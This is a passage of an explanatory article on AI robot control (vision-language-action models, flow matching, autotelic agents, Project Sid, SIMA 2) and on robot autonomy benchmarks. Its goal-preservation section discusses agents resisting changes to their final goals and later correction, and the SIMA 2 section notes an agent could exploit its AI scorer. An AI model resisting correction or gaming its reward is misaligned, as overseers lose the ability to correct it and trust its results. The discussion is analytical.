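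Chunks typically cover about a second. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts 50 movements at a time and can run at 50 per second. The policy in *RoboQuest* (2026) predicts 20 movements at 20 per second. The robot doesn't have to finish a chunk before it looks again. In *PrT-Flow* (2026), it executes the first part, takes new observations and predicts a new chunk. According to Kadam and Parsa, chunks reduce how much small errors compound. But the robot moves without new information until the next prediction, so a long chunk works better at a table where nothing else is moving than in a kitchen with a toddler in it.

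Most VLAs use only the current observation. Kadam and Parsa give two reasons: long histories are expensive to process, and a policy trained on them can pick up cues that don't cause the right action. A VLA with no memory can't tell from a closed cupboard whether the watering can is already inside. A planner that has followed the whole job can make up for this. Kadam and Parsa write the arrangement as a product of two policies:

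$$\pi_{\text{high}}(z_t \mid I_{0:t}, \ell_t)\;\; \pi_{\text{low}}(A_t \mid I_t, q_t, z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current sub-task, such as "pick up the watering can". The high-level policy chooses it from the user's instruction $\ell_t$ and all the images so far. The low-level policy then chooses movements from the current images, the joint positions and the sub-task. It doesn't receive $\ell_t$, so if the high-level policy mistakenly sends "pick up the kettle", the low-level policy can't check that sub-task against the user's instruction.

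A single network can serve as both policies. In *RoboQuest*, one model first writes the sub-task as text and then produces movements to carry it out. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), on a later model from Physical Intelligence, describes a similar system that updates its sub-task less often than its movements.

### Learning from people who steer

A VLA learns its policy through training. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web, and then train it on recordings of people steering robots. For the first *Gemini Robotics* (2025), operators recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations on a fleet of two-armed robots over 12 months. Each moment of a recording pairs the camera and joint-sensor readings with the operator's next movement. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the operator's movements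 more likely.

The recordings also need to be paired with instructions. Figure collected about 500 hours of teleoperation for *Helix*, the first version of its VLA, without writing an instruction for every clip. A second AI model later processed the clips and generated an instruction that could have led to each result. Some of the link between words and movements in Helix therefore depends on how accurately that model inferred what people were doing.

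Web training supplies knowledge that the demonstrations lack. For example, when someone asked a Helix robot to "Pick up the desert item", it chose a toy cactus. This knowledge may help less with completing whole tasks. Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of another VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. Data from other robots and other places mattered more in homes the robot had never entered.

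A skilled operator rarely drops anything, so good demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Black and colleagues point out that a policy trained only on such recordings doesn't learn how to recover, while one trained only on rougher recordings learns to work clumsily. They therefore trained $\pi_0$ in two phases, first on more than 10,000 hours of varied data and then on a smaller set of careful demonstrations for difficult tasks such as folding laundry. The robot learns to recover from mistakes in the first phase and to make fewer of them in the second.

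A robot trained only by imitation also has little chance of surpassing its operators. The $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ developers added reinforcement learning, so the robot learns from its own attempts as well as from experts' demonstrations and corrections. As Kadam and Parsa explain it, one network estimates how much better than expected each action turned out, and the policy learns to distinguish better actions from worse ones. This more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time on its hardest tasks, which included making espresso and assembling boxes.

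### Moving into a new body

A policy for one robot doesn't automatically work on another. A two-armed table robot has no legs and may have simple pincers for fingers, and the number that bends its elbow might turn another robot's wrist. Developers deal with this partly by training one model on several robot bodies and giving it an input that identifies the one it is controlling. Kadam and Parsa describe models that receive a text label for the robot, and others that learn a code for each source of data.

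Gemini Robotics 1.5 learned from two kinds of two-armed robot and the Apollo humanoid. It could then make one robot do some tasks that operators had demonstrated only on another. DeepMind credits part of this to a method it calls Motion Transfer, but Kadam and Parsa note that the company doesn't describe the design, so other researchers can't check why it works. The method helped less on the humanoid, whose body differs most from the others.

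When a robot's body wasn't in the original training data, developers collect new demonstrations and train the model further. DeepMind's smaller on-device VLA needs relatively few demonstrations. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), success rose with more hours of data, to about 76% on one new robot but only 53% on another. A buyer with an unusual robot would still need to test the model on it.

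### Movements as words, or out of noise

A VLA also has to turn its computations into numbers for the motors. In the older method, developers divide the range of each joint into small intervals and assign each interval a token, one of the units in which a language model produces text. The model then generates a movement one token at a time, as it would a sentence.

This works well with existing language models, but it is slow. A robot with 14 joints that needs 50 movements a second would have to produce 700 tokens a second. Most movements are smooth, so developers can compress the sequence and describe a whole curve with a few tokens. Kadam and Parsa report that with one such method, FAST, models that produce tokens match those that use diffusion, a close relative of the method below, and train up to five times faster.

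The newer method, flow matching, produces the whole chunk at once, starting with random numbers and turning them into a smooth motion. During training, Black and colleagues take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ and mix them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the operator's movement. The network receives the mixture and the observation, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, $A - \epsilon$. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit their own rule for generating movements.) When the robot is working there is no demonstration to copy, so it starts with noise and repeatedly moves a little way in the direction $v_\theta$ that the network predicts:

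$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t)$$

They use ten steps, so $\delta = 0.1$. In a simplified example, a chunk contains only one number, the gripper's height on a scale from −1 to 1. The random starting value is −0.4 and a good height would be 0.6. If the network correctly predicts the difference of 1.0 each time, every step adds 0.1, and the value reaches 0.6 after ten steps. A real chunk contains hundreds of such numbers, and the network adjusts them together so that they form one coherent reaching motion.

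The noise can also affect what the robot does. If there are two good routes around the vase, one random start may lead to the left and another to the right. The same robot could therefore act differently on two occasions, even with identical images and instructions.

Developers can combine the two methods. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ learns to predict tokens, but a separate part of the network, trained by flow matching, produces the movements. During training, the developers stop that part from altering the rest of the model, because an untrained component can damage what the vision-language model has already learned.

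### Which layer makes which choice?

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three control layers, each running at its own speed. The speed listed for System 2 in the table comes from the original Helix, because Figure says only that this layer works slowly in Helix 02.

| Layer | Updates per second | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7–9 | Steps, such as carrying the bowls to the counter |
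| System 1 | 200 | Movements, as target positions for every joint from legs to fingers |
| System 0 | 1,000 | Motor commands that carry out those movements and keep the robot balanced |

At these speeds, System 1 sets about 25 targets for each update from System 2, and System 0 sends five rounds of motor commands for each target. If a bowl starts to slip, System 1 can respond to the touch sensors in the fingertips before System 2 has processed another image. System 0 can adjust the robot's balance even sooner. It learned to do this in simulation, from more than 1,000 hours of data on how people move.

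Figure writes that System 2 "reasons slowly about goals". But in the company's four-minute kitchen demonstration, people had already set the goal of unloading and reloading a dishwasher, and System 2 put the steps in order. The robot also closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. System 2 doesn't specify how to coordinate the arms and legs, so this movement probably came from System 1, which learned from people and may have learned the movement from them.

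DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model handled the difference in speed by splitting its vision-language-action model (VLA) between a data centre and the robot. It took about a quarter of a second to turn an observation into a chunk of movements. Because each chunk held several movements, the robot could still make 50 a second, but it would make about 12 before a new observation could affect what it did. DeepMind recommends putting conventional controllers beneath its on-device VLA to avoid collisions and control balance and force. These controllers can change how the hand reaches the position the VLA chooses.

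### Letting a general model run the robot

A general-purpose AI model can also control a robot without being trained to produce movements. It looks at the camera images and writes commands, much as a coding agent writes a program. DeepMind tried this in 2025 with its first embodied reasoning model, which completed about half of a set of simulated tasks but couldn't fold a dress because its grasps weren't precise enough. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes what a much stronger general model, released in October, can do.

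In one demonstration, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm on its back. The task was to put two drink cans into a pedal bin. Pressing the pedal is awkward because Spot has to balance on three legs while holding a can over the opening. Argon built a model of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and practised balancing there. Then the real Spot pressed the pedal and dropped the can in.

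Practising in simulation helps because a simulated Spot can fall over as often as necessary. The prompt gave Argon part of the procedure. It included the locations of the two cans, one behind the robot and the other on a black table to its left, and named a ready-made skill for moving Spot and picking things up. It also specified the front-right foot and required a check that the foot was centred on the pedal, as well as two further AI agents, one to verify the foot and the other the hand. The prompt didn't mention simulation, but the ready-made skill may have, so it is unclear whether practising was Argon's idea. Argon did have to find a stance that kept the robot upright and work out when each check had passed.

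A second demonstration used a simple robot arm, a fallen mug and a crumpled napkin. Argon had to stand the mug up and put the napkin inside. On each turn, it received an image from a camera on the arm's wrist, described the image in one sentence, and sent a short command, such as `robot.grasp`, which takes a position, a height and the gripper's angles.

Here too, people had done much of the work. They had drawn a grid on the image, with lines two centimetres apart and coordinates in yellow, so that Argon could read off the mug's position. They had written the commands for grasping, placing and moving until contact. Their prompt included three outlines of the job, the coarsest with two to four commands and the finest with up to twenty, and instructions for what to do if a grasp failed. Argon still had to select an outline, fill in the numbers and decide from each picture whether the last command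 had worked.

Argon therefore chose the steps within a framework that people had built, and the commands already contained much of what a VLA would have learned about movement. The advantage over a VLA is that engineers can give the arm a new task by changing a prompt instead of collecting demonstrations. But Argon takes time to write a sentence and a command on every turn. This delay is fine when the object is a mug that stays still, but a fast layer would have to catch a glass sliding off a tray.

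### Where is the behaviour written down?

By contrast, a scripted industrial arm that moves watering cans from a conveyor to a bin follows steps written out in its program. An engineer can open the program and find the line with the bin's coordinates, the line that opens the gripper, and perhaps a condition that makes the arm wait if no can has arrived. If the cans land three centimetres too far to the left, she can correct one number. She can also work out, before she switches the arm on, what it will do when the conveyor is empty.

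Older humanoids used more elaborate scripts. Figure describes separate controllers for walking and handling objects, joined by rules that made the robot walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again. These programs could be very hard to understand, and probably few people knew every line of the code that Figure replaced with System 0. But a patient programmer could in principle find the lines that made the old robot lean too far.

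A VLA has no line of code about watering cans. The VLA $\pi_0$ has 3.3 billion weights, and the same weights help to produce many different movements. An engineer can read all of them and still not know how the robot will grip a wet handle. She has to try it, preferably with several handles, and even then she learns only about the cases she tried. If the robot grips too hard, she can train it on more demonstrations, but that may also change how it holds a glass.

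The Gemini Robotics Team says that people can use the written thoughts of a model such as Gemini Robotics 1.5 to inspect the robot's plans and predict its next steps. A thought such as "pick up the water bottle with the left hand" can help someone standing on the left anticipate the movement. But it leaves out the force of the grip and the exact path of the arm, which the network computes afterwards from both the images and the words. Helix offers less to read, because System 2 passes System 1 a list of numbers that nobody can translate directly into a sentence.

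Ordinary text and code still determine some of a modern robot's behaviour. Anyone with access to the program around ER 2 can read the once-a-second prompt and the list of tools. If the only tools open and close a gripper and move one arm, the planner can't send the robot into the next room. An inspector learns much less from the list when one of the tools is a VLA that accepts any sentence. They can see that the planner can send it "pick up the watering can", but they can't rule out "pick up the knife".

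## Can an agent choose its own goals?

Some agents already choose which task to attempt next, and a few invent their own tasks. In the best-known examples, though, people wrote either the rule for choosing or the larger purpose the tasks had to serve. Philosophers and AI theorists disagree about whether a more capable agent could replace that purpose too.

### The goal as an input

A VLA that accepts "pick up the watering can" will accept many other sentences, and it computes the same movements whoever wrote them. So the author of the sentence could be another piece of software, or another part of the same agent. Researchers call such a network a goal-conditioned policy, because its next action depends on the goal as well as on the situation. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field,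 write it as a function:

$$\Pi : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{Z}_{\mathcal{G}} \to \mathcal{A}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy for a single reward, so a robot that has learned to push a block to the left edge of a table must start again if somebody wants the block on the right. A goal-conditioned policy $\Pi$ takes a situation from the set $\mathcal{S}$ and a coded goal from the set $\mathcal{Z}_{\mathcal{G}}$, and returns an action from the set $\mathcal{A}$. If the robot receives the target position as its goal, much of what it learns about pushing left also helps it push right.

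In this scheme a goal has two parts: a compact description $z_g$ and a function that measures whether the agent has reached it. For the block, the function could be

$$R(s \mid z_g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\varphi(s)$ is the block's position in situation $s$, $D$ is the distance to the target, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, say two centimetres. If the block stops one centimetre from the target, the robot gets a reward of 1. If it stops five centimetres away, the robot gets nothing.

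Since the same function works for any target, the robot can learn from its failures. Suppose it aims for the left edge but the block skids to the front edge. The attempt earns nothing for the original goal, but it would have earned 1 if the goal had been the front edge, so the robot can store it as a successful example of reaching the front. This method, called hindsight learning, greatly reduces the number of attempts an agent needs.

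An engineer usually supplies an agent's goals. An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", generates its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. It observes its situation, picks a goal, tries to reach it, and stores what happened. Then it calculates its reward, improves its policy, and adjusts how it picks the next goal. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a curriculum that the agent makes for itself, starting with easy goals and moving on to harder ones.

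### Practising where success is changing

An agent that picked its goals at random would waste most of its time, because some goals are trivial and others are impossible. One solution comes from research on curiosity. In the 1990s, researchers proposed rewarding a machine for getting better at predicting what would happen. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested rewarding it for getting better at doing things. Such an agent prefers goals at which its success rate has recently changed. Researchers call the size of that change the agent's learning progress.

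In the simplest version, the agent practises each goal in proportion to its learning progress:

$$p_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of practice that goal $i$ receives and $\Delta_i$ is the recent change in the success rate. With three goals, the rule could work out like this:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Change | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
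| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 9% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 91% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |

The changes add up to 0.22, so B gets 0.20/0.22 of the practice. The agent has mastered C, and A is probably still too hard. Once success at B levels off, most of the practice will move to A if the agent has begun to improve at it.

The rule treats a fall in success the same as a rise, so an agent can return to a skill it is losing. If success at C fell from 0.95 to 0.85, C would get 31% of the practice. But an agent that never tries C can't notice the fall, so a practical version has to spend some time on goals that show no progress. Colas and colleagues also describe a variant that multiplies learning progress by the failure rate, to favour goals at which the agent still often fails. In the table's example, that variant would give A 18% and B 82%.

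Learning progress has an advantage over the more obvious rule of practising goals of medium difficulty. If an agent's goal is to make a fair coin land heads, it will succeed about half the time and never improve. The medium-difficulty rule would keep it flipping coins forever, whereas a rule based on learning progress would have it move on. But the agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of attempts. With 20 flips before and 20 after, luck alone will often change the measured success rate by 0.15 or more, which looks like rapid learning. More attempts would fix this, but they are slow on a physical robot.

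The designer of this agent still chose the list of goals, the test of success for each, and the rule that uses progress to decide what to practice. Colas and colleagues distinguish four things an autotelic agent might learn: how to describe goals, which descriptions count as valid goals, how to reward success, and which goal to try next. They call an agent autotelic even if it learns only the last, and they report that most systems rely on goals and rewards that engineers defined.

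Some agents go further and invent new goals. One called IMAGINE learned to judge its success from descriptions of its earlier attempts, and it recombined the words in those descriptions into goals it had never met. An agent like this that knows "grow the red plant" and "grasp the blue lamp" might try to grow the blue lamp, which is a new goal but an impossible one. But its designers still decided that it should look for new goals, much as someone might tell a household robot to learn something every day.

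It can also be unclear whether the agent or something outside it is choosing. Agent57, a program that plays video games, selects at the start of each episode how to balance the game's score against a reward for exploring. Its developers didn't describe these balances as goals. Colas and colleagues point out that, without any change to the program, Agent57 counts as autotelic (choosing its own goals) if we treat the balance as a goal and the selecting mechanism as part of the agent.

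### A thousand agents in Minecraft

When several agents share a world, each one's choice of goal affects what the others can achieve. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes two agents that exchange messages to help them coordinate their goals. In *Project Sid* (2024), Ahn, Becker and colleagues at Fundamental Research Labs put between ten and more than a thousand language-model agents into Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. These agents didn't learn by practice as autotelic agents do. Language models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote their goals.

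Each agent had ten modules, including memory, goal generation, social awareness and speech. The modules ran at the same time and shared one record of the agent's state, so an agent could react to a threat while a slower module was still planning. The central controller, which formed the agent's intentions, received only part of this record, and the developers controlled which part. They could make an agent very sociable, for example, by always including social information.

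In the experiment on roles, 30 agents with identical personalities lived in a village for 20 minutes. All had the goal of surviving and creating an efficient village, and each wrote itself a new or repeated subgoal every five to ten seconds. In a separate call, GPT-4o then inferred each agent's role from its recent subgoals. The agents settled into roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and their actions generally matched these roles. For instance, farmers gathered seeds and guards made fences. Without the social modules, which let agents work out what the others were doing, the roles were more alike and didn't last.

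The agents chose these roles themselves, but the prompts did much to shape their choices. The prompts contained the instruction "You need to find one subgoal aligned with your goal", a summary of what the others were doing, and a ban on becoming a builder. They also instructed each agent to keep its subgoal until it had accomplished it, which must have helped the roles last. The agents' memories included the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, so it isn't very surprising that some took up farming and mining. The researchers also chose the shared goal, and the roles changed when they changed it. A military society produced scouts and strategists, and an artistic village produced curators and collectors.

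The tax experiment involved 25 ordinary villagers, three campaigners and an election manager. Every two minutes, the villagers received a signal to put part of their belongings into a community chest. At first they paid about 20%, as the written constitution required, although nobody enforced it. Halfway through each 20-minute run, the constitution changed according to a vote. In one run with campaigners against tax, the required rate fell to 5–10% and the villagers then paid 9% on average. When the researchers blocked changes to the constitution, payments stayed level, so the villagers were responding to the rule and not just to the campaigning.

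This is decent evidence that the agents could follow a changing rule and influence each other's votes, but poor evidence that they worked out what they wanted from a tax system. The sample prompt for an anti-tax campaigner contained the opinion that the rate should be "around 5-10%", the rate the villagers ended up with.

To study how ideas spread, Ahn and colleagues ran 500 agents in and around six towns. They also ran more than 1,000, but that overloaded the game server and agents sometimes stopped responding. Different topics caught on in different towns. Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about the environment, while those in Clearwater liked pranks. The researchers also created 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and prompted them to convert everyone they could. The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

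However, the experiment counted an agent as a convert as soon as it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so one that said "I don't believe in the Spaghetti Monster" would have qualified. Agents couldn't lose the status later, so the count could never fall. The experiment tracked how those words spread through a single simulated society, and we can't tell from it how many agents took up the priests' goal.

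Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lacked robust innate drives such as survival and curiosity, and that models trained on human knowledge can't show how a society would invent democracy from scratch. The company has since moved towards more ordinary work. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, reports that the company raised $33 million and now offers a spreadsheet agent called Shortcut. An accountant who uses Shortcut presumably wants it to finish the accounts rather than pursue goals of its own.

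### SIMA 2 and the tasks it practises

A year after Project Sid, DeepMind tried a method closer to the autotelic one, in which an agent learns new skills from tasks that people didn't write. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a small Gemini model that DeepMind trained further, mainly on recordings of human players. Gemini models without this training succeeded at only 3–7% of the team's test tasks, while SIMA 2 came fairly close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on.

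Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) says the agent can go on to learn new games "exclusively through self-directed play". A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the game and proposes a task the agent can probably do from its current position. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Developers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the process. The task setter can also identify the agent's weaker skills and concentrate on them, which is roughly what the learning-progress rule does, but using words instead of a formula.

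In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score overtook that of experienced human players. The team fixed these tasks in advance so that it could measure improvement separately from the task setter. The result shows that the agent could improve without new human demonstrations, but the test did not measure whether it could choose its own goals.

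The scores also warrant some caution, because the Gemini model that gave them had also provided the scores used in training. An agent trained this way may partly learn to do whatever the model scores highly. The team had reduced this risk by adjusting the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos, but with further training the agent could still learn to exploit any remaining errors.

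In a second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. The researchers prompted it to concentrate on skills that would help the agent advance in ASKA, such as crafting and building. They then tested the trained agent by giving it a series of instructions themselves. Within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had. This result is harder to fake than a score because the shelter is either present in the game or not. The paper gives no overall success rate for the tasks that the task setter invented, so the shelter is the best available measure of how useful they were.

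The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates worlds a player can move around in. SIMA 2 practised in generated cities, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and often gained 25 points or more on a task. It also improved on most of the test tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. Again, the researchers had divided the tasks into sets beforehand.

Whether SIMA 2 set its own goals depends on which part of it counts as the agent. The model that presses the keys did not, because it took instructions from the task setter just as it would from a person, so calling it "self-directed" is misleading. The term is fair for the three models as a whole, which did choose what to practise, though only within the aim that the researchers had written into the task setter's prompt.

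No successor to SIMA 2 seems to have appeared in 2026. In November, the SIMA link in the site menu on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page still led to SIMA 2. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) did announce a better world generator, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Better worlds would give an agent like SIMA 2 more to practise on, but the developers would still have to decide the purpose of the practice.

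### Would a capable agent keep its final goals?

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The AI theorist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that a sufficiently capable agent would usually protect its final goals from change. Their reasoning applies most directly to an agent that gives each outcome a number, using a rule called a utility function, and chooses the option with the highest expected score.

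Suppose the agent's current utility function is $U$ and it could replace it with another, $U'$. Let $a_U$ be the best plan according to $U$ and $a_{U'}$ the best plan according to $U'$. The agent hasn't switched yet, so it judges both plans by $U$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a_U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a_{U'}]$$

This must be true because $a_U$ is by definition the plan that does best on $U$. Suppose a household robot's only final goal is a tidy flat. It expects the flat to be tidy 90% of the time if it keeps this goal, and 40% of the time if its goal changes to tending the garden. It would reject the change, even if it expected to garden very well.

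The mathematics is sound, but it compares only the plans and leaves out other effects of changing goals. If the owner promised to hire a full-time cleaner once the robot switched to gardening, switching might produce a tidier flat, and the robot would have a reason to do it. The argument also assumes that the agent has a utility function and can predict what a change would do. It therefore establishes a strong tendency in one kind of agent, not a law about all intelligent machines.

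*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) challenges the view that an artificial agent can't rationally change its final goal. Totschnig thinks this view relies on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He argues that a machine could be autonomous in the philosopher's sense, deciding for itself what its goal will be. He claims only that this is possible in general, not that anyone could build such a machine today. According to Uppsala University's The Ethics Blog (2022), he argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world might reconsider its final goals when new knowledge made this necessary.

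An agent's final goal could change as it learns more about the world. For example, a medical robot might have the final goal of keeping its patients' four humours in balance, as doctors once tried to do. If it studied modern biology and found that the humours don't exist, no plan would serve that goal better than any other, so the goal would give it no reason to resist a new one. The robot might reasonably decide to pursue its patients' health instead.

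A defender of fixed goals could reply that the robot's final goal was always health, and that the humours were a mistaken theory of how to achieve it. This is plausible for the medical robot. But if we can call any goal a mere means after an agent has dropped it, then nothing an agent does could count as changing a final goal. The claim that final goals stay fixed would be impossible to refute and useless for predicting anything. To test it fairly, researchers would have to write down the agent's final goal before the agent learns anything new.

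The way people change their values gives Totschnig's view some support. A man who grew up putting family honour above everything may come to reject it after reading widely and living abroad, and we wouldn't call him irrational. The Ethics Blog objects that Totschnig is still projecting a human self-image onto AI. I think this weakens a prediction that advanced AI will revise its goals, but does little to weaken the claim that some AI could.

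The two sides are therefore less opposed than they look, and which is right about a given machine depends on how people build it. An agent with an explicit utility function, good foresight and the power to edit itself would probably protect that function from change. In a large neural network, the system's goals may be mixed up with what it has learned about the world, so further learning changes both. Such a change wouldn't necessarily be the self-government Totschnig has in mind, since an agent can drift into new goals without considering any reasons for them.

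Either answer would create a problem for developers. According to Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, if goals stay fixed, people who want a friendly AI must work out how to specify friendliness as a utility function. They would need to get it right early, because the agent might resist a later correction. If agents can revise their goals, even a well-specified goal may not last. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler says the most vivid fear about self-governing AI is of a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge radically from ours.

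Neither Project Sid nor SIMA 2 can settle the dispute, because neither let an agent change its final goal. The villagers in Project Sid could reconsider their subgoals every few seconds, but only the researchers could edit the village's goal. Training changed SIMA 2's behaviour, but SIMA 2 did not decide to make that change. Similarly, an agent that chooses what to practise based on its learning progress can switch from one goal to another, but it cannot rewrite the rule it uses to choose.

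A better experiment might put the village's goal in a file that the agents could edit, and make sure they understood what editing it would do. If they left the file alone, that would be some evidence for Omohundro and Bostrom's view. If they rewrote it, researchers would still have to find out whether the agents had reasons of their own or were imitating people who change their minds.

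## How much do today's machines decide without people?

Robots already carry restaurant meals along city streets, film pipes on the seabed and pick goods in warehouses with little human help. They are much less dependable in homes. A humanoid that Figure tested in 30 unfamiliar houses in September 2026 completed its chores a little more than half the time. People chose the goal in all these cases, so the results measure how well a machine handles the movements and steps of an assigned job.

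### Fourteen tasks and five grades

Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 concrete tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI. They left out scripted and teleoperated machines, which include most of the industrial robots now at work. For each task, they looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and collected evidence on its reliability, cost, speed compared with a person's, and ability to cope with new objects and places.

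| Grade | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Cabling a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
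| Pilot | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

Of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking received one of the top two grades. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items between storage compartments and adjusts its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, though an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%.

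Sorting parcels is harder because the robot also has to turn each one until a scanner can read the barcode. Figure's humanoid did this for an hour in an uncut video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but it was about four times slower than an average worker.

Success with laundry depends heavily on the item. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. That is roughly one napkin every 100 seconds, which seems too slow for the reported 60% of human speed unless the folds were elaborate. DYNA's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months.

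Robots have barely begun to assemble furniture. One at Berkeley could hold the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in position, but it handled only one type of plank, the last plank had special handles, and a person drove in all the screws.

Robots that mainly travel do better because small errors matter less. A delivery robot can drift ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but a robot hand that far off would miss the glass it was reaching for. Wheeled robots deliver food at about 7 km/h in a few cities, though they occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Driverless taxis, which can call on remote staff for help, are spreading quickly. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where no pilot on Earth could have steered it because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

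Most of the robots in the review are three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, since robots can work 20 hours a day. In a factory, though, long hours only partly make up for their slowness. A robot that is five times slower than a person does in 20 hours what the person does in four. Speed matters less at home, where the owner can leave the robot folding towels while she is out.

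Two people assigned the grades using their own judgement, and some of their evidence is indirect. For instance, they infer that underwater vehicles are well over 99% reliable from the fact that several organisations have kept using them for years. This is reasonable, but a company might also keep using a less reliable machine if its staff could rescue it cheaply.

### Coping with a new room

Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. A robot's skill transfers if it still works with new objects, in new places or on new tasks without extensive retraining. Suppose a robot folds a family's towels perfectly, and the family then buys thicker towels and moves the laundry basket. If the robot fails until an engineer records new demonstrations, its skill hasn't transferred.

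Poor transfer of skills to new settings limits a robot's autonomy because people have to prepare it for each situation before it can act alone. An online retailer can prepare a robot once for a warehouse and then keep the shelves and lighting the same for years, but families often move their furniture. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls transfer a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity, because even a simple chore changes when each home has different objects in different places.

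A demonstration can easily hide a robot's reliance on familiar objects or places. In one of Physical Intelligence's videos, a robot turned a key in a lock, which takes great precision. But Rivière and Denain noticed that it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that same lock. The company had better evidence that its robots could tidy unfamiliar homes. It trained a model on data from around 104 homes, and in new homes that model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try.

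Figure then ran a larger test in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Adcock (2026) said in September that the company was "doing tasks without any new training". The robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to put away toys, make a bed and fold towels. It had never been in these homes, and its training data for the three chores did not include the test objects. However, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had trained it on the same chores elsewhere. The test therefore measured transfer to new places and objects, but not to new tasks.

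The robot got no credit unless it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. With that many attempts, chance would usually move the result by no more than about five percentage points either way. A second model, with the same training on the three chores but without Figure's earlier training on recordings of people, succeeded in only 9%. Figure ran the comparison itself, but it held everything else constant and evaluated the attempts blind, so this is good evidence that the recordings helped.

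Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market, even at $20,000. At 56%, Helix 2.5 is well short of that. It is also slow, taking more than five minutes for four towels according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It is even further from Adcock's 2026 target of days of useful work in an unfamiliar home.

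Figure also chose the chores. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a much lower success rate for household tasks, about 12%, from Stanford's AI Index. The tests differed, so the gap between 12% and 56% doesn't show how much robots improved over the summer.

### Success rates task by task

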